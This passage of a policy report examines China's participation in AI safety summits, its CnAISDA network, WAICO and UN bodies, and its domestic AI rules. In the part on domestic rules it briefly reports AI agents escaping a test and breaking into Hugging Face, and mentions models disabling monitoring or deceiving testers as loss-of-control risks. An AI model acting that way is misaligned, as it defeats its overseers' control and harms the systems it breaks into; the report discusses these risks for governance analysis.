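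Zhipu is very unlikely to have signed a document promoted by foreign governments if Beijing strongly objected. But even if Beijing permitted the signing, that is much weaker than endorsing the document. Zhipu's promise covered only its own models and gave foreign testers no right to examine them.

### Paris, February 2025: China signs and Washington does not

China sent a far more senior figure to the Paris summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the delegation as Xi Jinping's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose writer attended several side events. Despite Zhang's rank, the delegation kept a low profile.

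China was among about 60 countries that endorsed the 2025 Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement mostly covered access to AI, its effect on work and its energy use, with much less on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and Britain, which had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not endorse it.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he criticised European regulation of technology. He was describing general policy, not responding to the statement in detail, but that policy explains the American refusal well enough. Britain had different objections. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

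The comparison with Seoul is difficult because Chinese officials have not explained themselves as openly. The closest thing to a reported reason comes from Geopolitechs, which says the Chinese delegation in Paris believed Washington had long tried to isolate China from AI governance and bring Europe into its camp. That view could explain why Beijing kept its distance from documents drafted by a small Western-led group. It explains less well why China stayed out of a ministerial statement that India, Indonesia and Nigeria all joined.

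Vance's criticism of European-style regulation shocked some of the Chinese in Paris, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. A few speculated that China and the EU might cooperate more closely, but most were sceptical because the two sides are so far apart on ideology and policy. Many also noticed that the summit had turned from safety towards innovation, and some expected the debate about existential risk to subside until scientists had stronger evidence.

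Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, made the most developed Chinese argument on record from Paris, in an exchange with Yoshua Bengio about releasing AI models openly. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws quickly, and that the secrecy of some large companies worried her more. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that problems in them are easier to spot. Their disagreement depends on whether defenders can repair a flaw before attackers use it, and neither offered a way to measure that.

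Chinese companies were more active than their government. Two start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined Zhipu in the Seoul commitments. Geopolitechs noticed that the organisers had added the two names to a website two days before the summit, without an announcement. Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French-led alliance on sustainable AI. By then, China's industry alliance had produced a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, with 17 Chinese signatories according to Singer and colleagues.

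### New Delhi, February 2026: everyone signs

India's summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, returning to the rank it had sent to Bletchley. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented his message as an argument for spreading control over AI among more countries.

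The most detailed account of the delegation comes from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG, 2026), which supplied two of the delegation's experts. Chen addressed the plenary on 19 February. He presented the Global AI Governance Initiative again and promised to help carry out a UN resolution on capacity-building. He acknowledged risks in general terms but spoke mostly about development and the needs of the Global South. Officials from the foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended.

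Before the plenary, Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, was China's expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. He took part in several rounds of consultation and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. China therefore had a chance to shape the New Delhi text as well as sign it, although I-AIIG does not identify any sentence that changed because of him. His colleague Wang Jingyu attended a side event on frontier AI safety science, which the Brookings Institution co-hosted.

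A participant cited in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, nonetheless called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" and blamed the Chinese New Year holiday. The two accounts can both be true, because a vice-minister and a few officials can represent a country at a plenary while its companies and researchers stay home. A visitor to the side events would mainly notice that those companies and researchers were missing.

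The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including China, the United States, Britain, Russia and Iran. Such broad support was possible because the declaration requires very little of its endorsers. The governments mostly "take note" of voluntary charters and platforms, which in diplomatic usage is weaker than adopting them. Although this series of meetings began as the AI Safety Summit, the declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In a short part on secure and trusted AI, the governments favour industry-led voluntary measures.

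The Bletchley and New Delhi summit declarations are the only ones that China, the United States and Britain all supported. In the Bletchley declaration, the three governments described a catastrophic danger but were vague about how they would respond, and in the New Delhi declaration they did not describe the danger.

Companies made separate promises in New Delhi, including one to produce evidence about how AI affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. China's endorsement of the declaration did not commit any Chinese company to these promises.

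Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. China's part in it is still unclear.

### Why China is outside the network of safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the small-group sessions at Bletchley and Seoul. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the same ten countries as the Bletchley testing statement, plus the EU. The leaders cited the earlier session and said they aimed to build a network "among key partners". They suggested that its members might exchange information about what models can do, incident reports, tests and datasets.

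In the Bletchley Declaration, China and the other participants had supported a similar-sounding idea, an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, but the declaration did not set up an institution for this general aim. When the US Commerce Department held the institutes' first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the discussions. The initial members were the Seoul group minus Germany and Italy, plus Kenya.

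*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, reported explanations that observers offered in private but did not choose between them. Some thought bureaucratic friction had stopped Beijing from creating an institute in time. Others suspected that the organisers wanted only like-minded members. A third explanation was that Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

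The sequence of events suggests that the organisers chose the members deliberately. The group already existed at Bletchley, where Britain and the United States were only just announcing the first two institutes, so having an institute can't have been the original condition of membership. Geopolitechs reports a stronger Chinese version of this view, that under President Biden the network was a way to standardise model testing within the West and so create unofficial regulation without China.

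China had no institute at the time of the San Francisco meeting, so nobody had to refuse one. It presented its own counterpart in February 2025, so the lack of an institute no longer explains why China remains outside the network. The counterpart does no testing, and members could reasonably ask what it would add to joint tests. Washington also faces a legal difficulty because one of the Chinese organisation's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations.

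Countries in the network can still work with Chinese institutions individually. Singapore has collaborated with the Beijing academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues. This cooperation may be useful, but it doesn't give China a say in how the network designs its tests.

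### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a response to this problem by a group of well-connected experts whom Beijing supported. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their history of the association, trace the idea to the Bletchley summit. Chinese scientists had already signed statements on extinction risk in 2023, and the new British and American AI safety institutes then gave them a model to copy.

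Public discussion of a national institute began at the Beijing academy's conference in June 2024, where the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a supervision system for AI *anquan*. It did not specify which dangers it meant, but supporters of an institute could now cite a Party document. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes, some apparently hoping theirs would become the national one.

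Beijing avoided choosing a winner by putting existing institutions into a network. According to DigiChina, the association's website listed eight members:

- Tsinghua University;
- Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
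- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT);
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

CAICT and CCID both belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CCID is an unusual member because it mainly supports industry groups, such as the semiconductor association, and had little role in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or argue for development among members mainly interested in safety. Two institutes that seemed obvious candidates, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a similar body in Shanghai, were not on the list.

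#### The founding date

The association began in February 2025, though some accounts date it to June, probably because the Carnegie Endowment published the paper by Singer and colleagues that month. DigiChina described the association's website and members on 6 February and expected an inaugural event on 11 February, during the Paris summit. Geopolitechs then reported the announcement from Paris.

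The public launch in Paris is the best founding date for China's counterpart to the safety institutes, although traces of its name appeared earlier. In September 2024, the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the UN about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and a website with the same Chinese name was online that month. But experts in Beijing said in the following weeks that nobody had yet announced a Chinese counterpart.

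#### Who leads it and what it can do

The association had not publicly named a director when it launched. Its website listed ten experts without giving them roles. Speakers at its first event included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; the policy scholar Xue Lan; and Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT. Fu Ying announced the association in an English-language newspaper article, although the website did not list her. The association is centred at Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and Fu all work, and it uses the university's address and telephone number.

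Yao has been unusually blunt about the danger of advanced AI. At Shanghai's AI conference in 2024, he compared it to a new and far more powerful species and warned that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing. His presence makes it hard to dismiss the project as just a diplomatic gesture, but it gives the association no power over the companies that build the models.

The association's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget in mid-2025, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs described the association as a loose network without a secretariat or any executive body. Its website was only in English, which suits an organisation meant to meet foreigners better than one meant to guide Chinese developers.

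The association also has no authority to test models, and no right to demand one from DeepSeek or Alibaba before release. Some members, including CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, run their own evaluations, which test for problems ranging from content that might damage China's image to help with dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

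The association's relationship to the state is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support but did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues think the sponsor may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Foreign officials who speak to the association can't easily tell whether they are hearing an expert's opinion or the government's position.

The association presented itself to foreigners in a document it circulated in Paris. The document kept the UN as the central forum but gave the safety institutes an important role in sharing good practice. It also proposed red lines for AI and warned of catastrophic or existential risks. The English version called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose such risks, while the Chinese version asked only for early warning of such systems. The difference may be a translator's choice,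 but only the English wording gives testers something to check.

The association's name differs similarly between the two languages, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues read this as an effort to stress safety abroad and growth at home.

They nonetheless see the association as a real victory for Chinese experts who worry about catastrophic risk. As evidence that it may have influence, they cite the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, whose official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Geopolitechs took the association's loose structure to mean that China had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. The Politburo summary is consistent with the association having influence, but many people advise the Politburo, and no public evidence connects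 the association to that part of the summary.

### China's part in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report lets Chinese experts take part in technical discussions without relying on the network. It also began at Bletchley. In its *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), Sunak's government announced that the countries represented there had agreed to support an independent scientific review of frontier AI, led by Bengio. China was one of those countries, so it backed the report at the same summit where it stayed out of the testing statement.

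Singer and colleagues count three Chinese scientists among those who helped oversee the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Zeng Yi sat on the expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI, was on the writing team, which drafted the text that advisers commented on. China also has a nominee on the advisory panel of the 2026 edition.

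Beijing can support such a review more easily than joint testing, because the review covers published research and doesn't require any company to hand over a model. For the same reason, the report is a poor substitute for the network. It can give Chinese and Western officials a common account of a danger, but only testing a particular model can show whether it is dangerous.

### The four summits compared

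In the table below, a text counts as one without China whether Beijing refused it or never had the chance to sign.

| Summit | Head of China's delegation | Government texts China joined | Government texts without China | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration; agreement to support the scientific report | Statement on safety testing | None in the testing statement |
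| Seoul, May 2024 | Not named in the official list of participants | None | Seoul Declaration; Statement of Intent on AI safety science; Ministerial Statement | Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier and Xi's special envoy | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | None known | MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology | AI Impact Summit Declaration | None known | Unclear |

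## What is China building at the United Nations and in Shanghai?

At the United Nations and in Shanghai, China drafts its own texts on AI governance, whereas at the AI summits its delegates mostly decided whether to sign what other governments had written. Since October 2023, it has put forward a statement of principles, a UN resolution, an action plan and the treaty that founded WAICO. All four are mainly about access to AI and economic development, and contain at most a few passages on severe risks.

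Many governments share that emphasis on capacity-building. Before the UN held its first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That priority makes sense for countries that have no frontier developers to regulate and struggle to get computing power.

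### From a statement of principles to a treaty

| Text | What Beijing wants states to do | Severe risks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Respect each other's sovereignty, give developing countries more say, discuss an international AI institution at the UN | Human control, testing by level of risk, action against misuse by terrorists and criminals | None |
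| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Help developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access | Almost nothing specific | A recommendation |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Build infrastructure, supply data, agree on standards, spread AI through industry | One section of 13 | None |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Join, pay contributions and cooperate on civilian AI | "Safe" is one of three stated aims for AI | Binds states that ratify it, once in force |

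In the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing asks governments to test AI systems, manage them according to risk and keep them under human control, as a Western testing institute might. In other passages, it criticizes American policy without naming the United States, for example by opposing exclusive groups and restrictions on technology. A government that endorsed the whole Initiative would be taking a position on export controls as well as on safety.

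Beijing also used the Initiative to support talks within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. China later founded an institution, WAICO, but set it up outside the UN with its own treaty.

The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote in July 2024, with US support. A few months earlier, China had joined the consensus on a US-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Neither resolution requires anyone to provide funding. The UN Secretary-General's later report on funding capacity-building covered voluntary options, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025).

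Beijing then sought support in smaller groups. In September 2025, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian political and security group, backed the UN's core role in AI. They also welcomed China's resolution and a "group of friends" on capacity-building, according to GMT8 Press (2025). Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine countries as issuing the declaration: Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. It does not list India, the group's tenth member. All nine had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026.

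China released the Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO. *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) opens by stating that AI brings both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, but it gives far more space to the opportunities. Most of its 13 sections cover topics such as digital infrastructure, data, energy use and the adoption of AI by public services.

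The section on *anquan* is nonetheless more practical than anything in the Initiative. Beijing proposes testing systems for risk, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies, but doesn't name a capability at which developers should stop or say who would receive that information. In another section, Beijing supports a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created a month later.

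Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that China's recent documents include guidelines for addressing loss of control. The documents they list include the Initiative, the Action Plan, and the domestic AI Safety Governance Framework, which is probably the source of those guidelines. Their own report goes further than the diplomatic texts, with a separate part on anticipating and preventing major global risks. The report was a World Internet Conference project, so Chinese experts can evidently discuss such risks at an official forum even when China's diplomats leave them out of a resolution.

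Xi promoted WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders on 1 November 2025, at the APEC meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)). He argued that the organisation could help set rules and make AI a public good for all countries. Tanner and colleagues point out that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting, which made it easier for Xi to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation.

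#### Shanghai's conference as a diplomatic venue

The World AI Conference is a trade fair as well as a policy meeting. Officials promised more than 1,400 guests, 140 forums and 300 product launches for the July 2026 conference. Five national ministries, including the foreign ministry and the planning commission, organised it with the Shanghai government.

That year the conference also became a major diplomatic event. Xi opened it in person for the first time, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Governments signed the WAICO agreement on the eve of the conference, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, came to the opening. The planning commission published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and a further action plan covering eight areas of cooperation, including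 safety governance. A visiting minister could sign their country up to WAICO and meet suppliers in the same week, which no UN meeting in Geneva offers on that scale.

### What the WAICO agreement provides

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its members are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". In 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*, the Chinese word for "safe" is *anquan*, which also means "secure", so the founding aim could cover cybersecurity or political security just as well as loss of control.

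Governments have stressed different parts of the agreement to their own publics:

- Kazakhstan's summary mentioned narrowing the technological gap and agreeing on common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only (Zakon.kz, *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*).
- Russia's listed more consistent technical standards, products that work together and support for open-source software. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko also hoped that membership would help sell Russian AI abroad (Interfax, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*, 2026).
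- Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that the purpose was to build consensus and capacity, so that the world would not split into countries with AI and countries without it.

An engineer in Tashkent could benefit from all of this, but these summaries don't include testing frontier models before release, reporting dangerous incidents or limiting what developers build. WAICO's members could later agree to add such work under the heading of safe development.

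The governments' summaries also leave out WAICO's organs, its voting rules and how members will divide the costs. These details will affect who runs it more than the stated aims will. A single member, such as Cuba or Brunei, could block a Chinese proposal if decisions require consensus, whereas under majority voting China would need allies but no particular one. If contributions depend on the size of each economy, as they broadly do at the UN, China would pay by far the largest share, which usually brings influence over staff and programmes regardless of the voting rules.

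#### Ratification

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Beijing Daily printed the full decision, which is one sentence long and contains no reservation. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, emphasizes that China ratified the agreement less than four months after the signing, before anyone else.

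Vesti.ru reported that Russia's decree of acceptance requires its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. China is the treaty's depositary, which means it keeps the treaty's records and receives each country's acceptance.

The WAICO agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and China and Russia account for two. Klerk.ru's date of 26 November for its entry into force can therefore be right only if a third country had also ratified it. China, as depositary, is the government best placed to confirm this. Its foreign ministry was still describing WAICO as an organisation in preparation on 9 November, according to Xinhua.

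#### Xi's 5,000 training places

The day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported (*Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026). He also offered cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. In the same speech he called for more awareness of AI's risks and for AI to stay under human control, and he criticised countries that stretch national security to cover AI.

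The training pledge is useful because people can check it later, but it's modest. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an even split would give each about 37 places. A place could mean a two-day seminar or a year of technical training, and InfoCom's account gives no timetable. It's also unclear whether any course will teach people to test models for dangerous capabilities, which would most directly link China's capacity-building offer to frontier safety.

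Experts at a discussion reported by the Brookings Institution suggested that China has so far built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than by making diplomatic commitments. That seems plausible, because a university in Lagos can download a Chinese model today, while WAICO still has to hire a secretariat.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the first signatories, and named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. These add up to 28, and SESEC's later regional totals suggest that the missing country was in Latin America or the Caribbean. NEWS.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* also names Algeria and South Africa. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) counts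 six post-Soviet members, all among the nine countries behind the SCO's 2025 declaration on AI.

On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats in Beijing signed for the other six (EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, but it did not name the latest in its statement.

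Speakers at the Brookings discussion on 23 July said that WAICO had few high-level signatories and few African participants. Ten of the 29 countries that had signed by then were African, a higher proportion than in the UN, but about three-quarters of African countries remained outside even after the July accessions. The claim about high-level signatories is debatable, since Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan all sent deputy prime ministers to the signing.

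No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. The governments that stayed out have given few public explanations, so their reasons have to be inferred. The Brookings speakers found no clear commitments in WAICO and called it more of an optics exercise. A rich country that already has testers, standards bodies and chips would gain little from an organisation built around helping countries that lack them, and joining would mean paying into a body that China hosts. Washington has a simpler reason to stay out, since it opposes global governance of AI in general.

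### China in the UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. China has two members on the panel, the most the Assembly allowed for any nationality.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

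According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries have about 10%. This is awkward for Beijing because China, though far behind the United States, has more of this computing power than all the countries it offers to speak for combined.

The dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 UN members invited along with companies, academics and civil society. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

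CAICT, a Chinese state institute and CnAISDA member, made a more technical proposal that week at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. It invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate large models. Sharing benchmarks is much easier than sharing models, though, and the invitation did not oblige any Chinese developer to open its systems to foreign testers.

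The UN forums may not last. The panel has a three-year term, and the Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. WAICO has no end date, so if UN members do not renew the dialogue, China's organisation could end up doing some of its work.

### Does WAICO support the UN or compete with it?

At a government press conference covered by CGTN, Beijing presented WAICO as a way to practise multilateralism and respond to the Global South. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Russia's foreign ministry said WAICO should treat the UN as the central forum for AI and support negotiations there (Rambler, *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по ИИ*).

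Tanner and colleagues see the same events as a sign that China wants to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". But some speakers at their own discussion thought WAICO was mostly optics. If they are right, WAICO can't do much to displace the UN until it has real commitments.

The agreement's wording partly supports Beijing's position. WAICO's members accept the purposes of the UN Charter, and the governments' summaries mention no requirement to favour WAICO over UN bodies in Geneva. But WAICO is independent and does not answer to the UN, whereas the ITU is a UN agency under a formal agreement. WAICO's work on standards could also overlap with the ITU's, and its training programmes with the UN's.

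Guterres linked WAICO to a Chinese proposal, not to any UN decision, so his remark is weaker support than it sounds. In the same speech he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO is open to every nation, but its 38 founders make up about a fifth of the UN's membership.

WAICO's membership gives critics a better argument than the text does. Every country behind the SCO's AI declaration belongs to WAICO and no G7 country does, which makes it look a lot like a political bloc. China also proposed the organisation, hosts it, is the depositary of its treaty and was the first to ratify it. But the bloc is loose. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, about three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. France included Brazil, another founder, among the partner countries in the G7's discussions in June.

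So the evidence fits better with China leading a second venue than with China replacing the UN. Whether WAICO becomes a rival to the UN will depend on what its members do. If they agree on positions in Shanghai and then vote together at the UN, WAICO would work as a caucus within it. The critics would have a much stronger case if members adopted standards that conflict with the ITU's.

Economic Daily, making Beijing's case, complained that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries are under-represented in it. WAICO may help with representation, but a new organisation that most countries haven't joined adds to the fragmentation unless it feeds its work into the UN.

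#### The American position

Washington objects to the UN's role as well as to China's. It voted against appointing the scientific panel's members in February 2026. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, represented it at working level at the Geneva dialogue, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The EU's representative instead asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

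China now defends the UN's role while the United States argues against it, whereas in 2024 the two governments let each other's resolutions pass. China has gained diplomatically from this change. It gives up little by defending the UN, because the UN has proposed no limits that would bind Chinese models.

The United States does organise other countries on AI, but around trade and supply chains. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it and 34 other nations, close to the number in WAICO, signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth. Several of the Brookings speakers doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan, and worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would push countries to see AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing. They also expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the two governments cooperated on specific problems, such as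 how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

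## Does China's practice at home match what its delegates say?

China's practice at home only partly matches what its delegates say. Delegates say abroad that AI must stay under human control, and Chinese regulators now describe loss of control in more detail than the diplomats do. But the rules companies must obey mostly cover the content that public chatbots produce. Severe risks appear mainly in guidance, which carries no penalty, and few Chinese developers have published tests for them.

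The contrast was unusually clear on 14 September 2026, when the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as fear-mongering and a Chinese standards committee published guidance warning that AI might improve itself beyond human control.

### Which rules bind companies

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Main subject | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Content, training data and user protection in public services | Little that is specific |
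| Cyber incident reporting measures, 2025 | Yes | Serious network incidents | Only if a model causes such an incident |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Yes, but it adds no duties for AI developers | General support for AI and its oversight | Nothing specific |
| Rules on human-like AI services, 2026 | Yes | Companion chatbots, especially for minors | Not their purpose |
| AI emergency response guidelines, 2025 | No | Sorting, grading and handling AI incidents | Not explicitly |
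| AI agent guidelines, May 2026 | Probably not by themselves | Adoption and control of agents | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–26 | No | A broad list of AI risks | Misuse and loss of control |
| National standard on agent safety | Yes, once issued; drafting had begun by September 2026 | Agents | Depends on the final text |

China has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into one, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Straits Times' version of a Reuters article.

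#### What the registration tests cover

The 2023 Interim Measures have the most practical force because they require a security assessment and filing before a public chatbot launches. Regulators can also inspect the training data, its labelling and the algorithms, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

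The test comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the Cyberspace Administration. Its 2024 requirements, which became a national standard the next year, list 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

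A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Human reviewers then sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it shouldn't answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer.

This test has a pass mark, which is more than most countries require before a chatbot launches, but it measures content control rather than frontier risk. To test content control, an examiner asks about a banned political subject and checks that the model refuses. To test for misuse, the examiner would have to measure whether the model helps a novice get further with a pathogen or a cyberattack. To test for loss of control, the examiner would have to give the model tools and a goal and watch whether it disables its monitoring.

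The categories overlap a little. A model that refuses to promote terrorism may also refuse some requests for weapons, and regulators who can inspect training data for political content could also inspect it for dangerous biology. But a high score on the registration test is no evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

#### What the rules miss

The Interim Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without registering it. Loss of control may well begin during internal use, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

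China's rules are weakest for open-weight models, which are the ones foreigners are most likely to use. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the risks from Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that have released powerful open-weight models.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration has required network operators to report serious incidents within hours. A model that attacked a hospital's computers would presumably trigger a report from the hospital, but a model that deceived its testers without damaging a network might not. TC260's September 2025 guidelines cover how to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents, but they are voluntary and do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's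 *AI Safety in China #23*.

#### New rules on companions and agents

The most detailed binding rules of 2026 concern chatbots that imitate people. Five central departments issued the rules in April, requiring security assessments and algorithm filings, as Xinhua reported in *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. The rules also ban virtual partners and family members for minors. Regulators dropped draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. This suggests that industry can get safety rules softened, though strict protection for children remained.

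AI agents are closer to the subject of the international talks. In May, the Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for high-risk sectors such as healthcare, and self-regulation for other sectors.

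News reports differ on whether these guidelines are rules. Reuters writes that they "require" action from developers, while Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* calls them implementation guidelines and lists 19 uses that the agencies want to encourage. They look more like a plan for regulation than a set of rules, with penalties to come from later standards.

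China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters article. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, thinks it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard includes tests for escape or deception, it would be China's first binding technical requirement aimed at loss of control.

### How the safety framework moved towards loss of control

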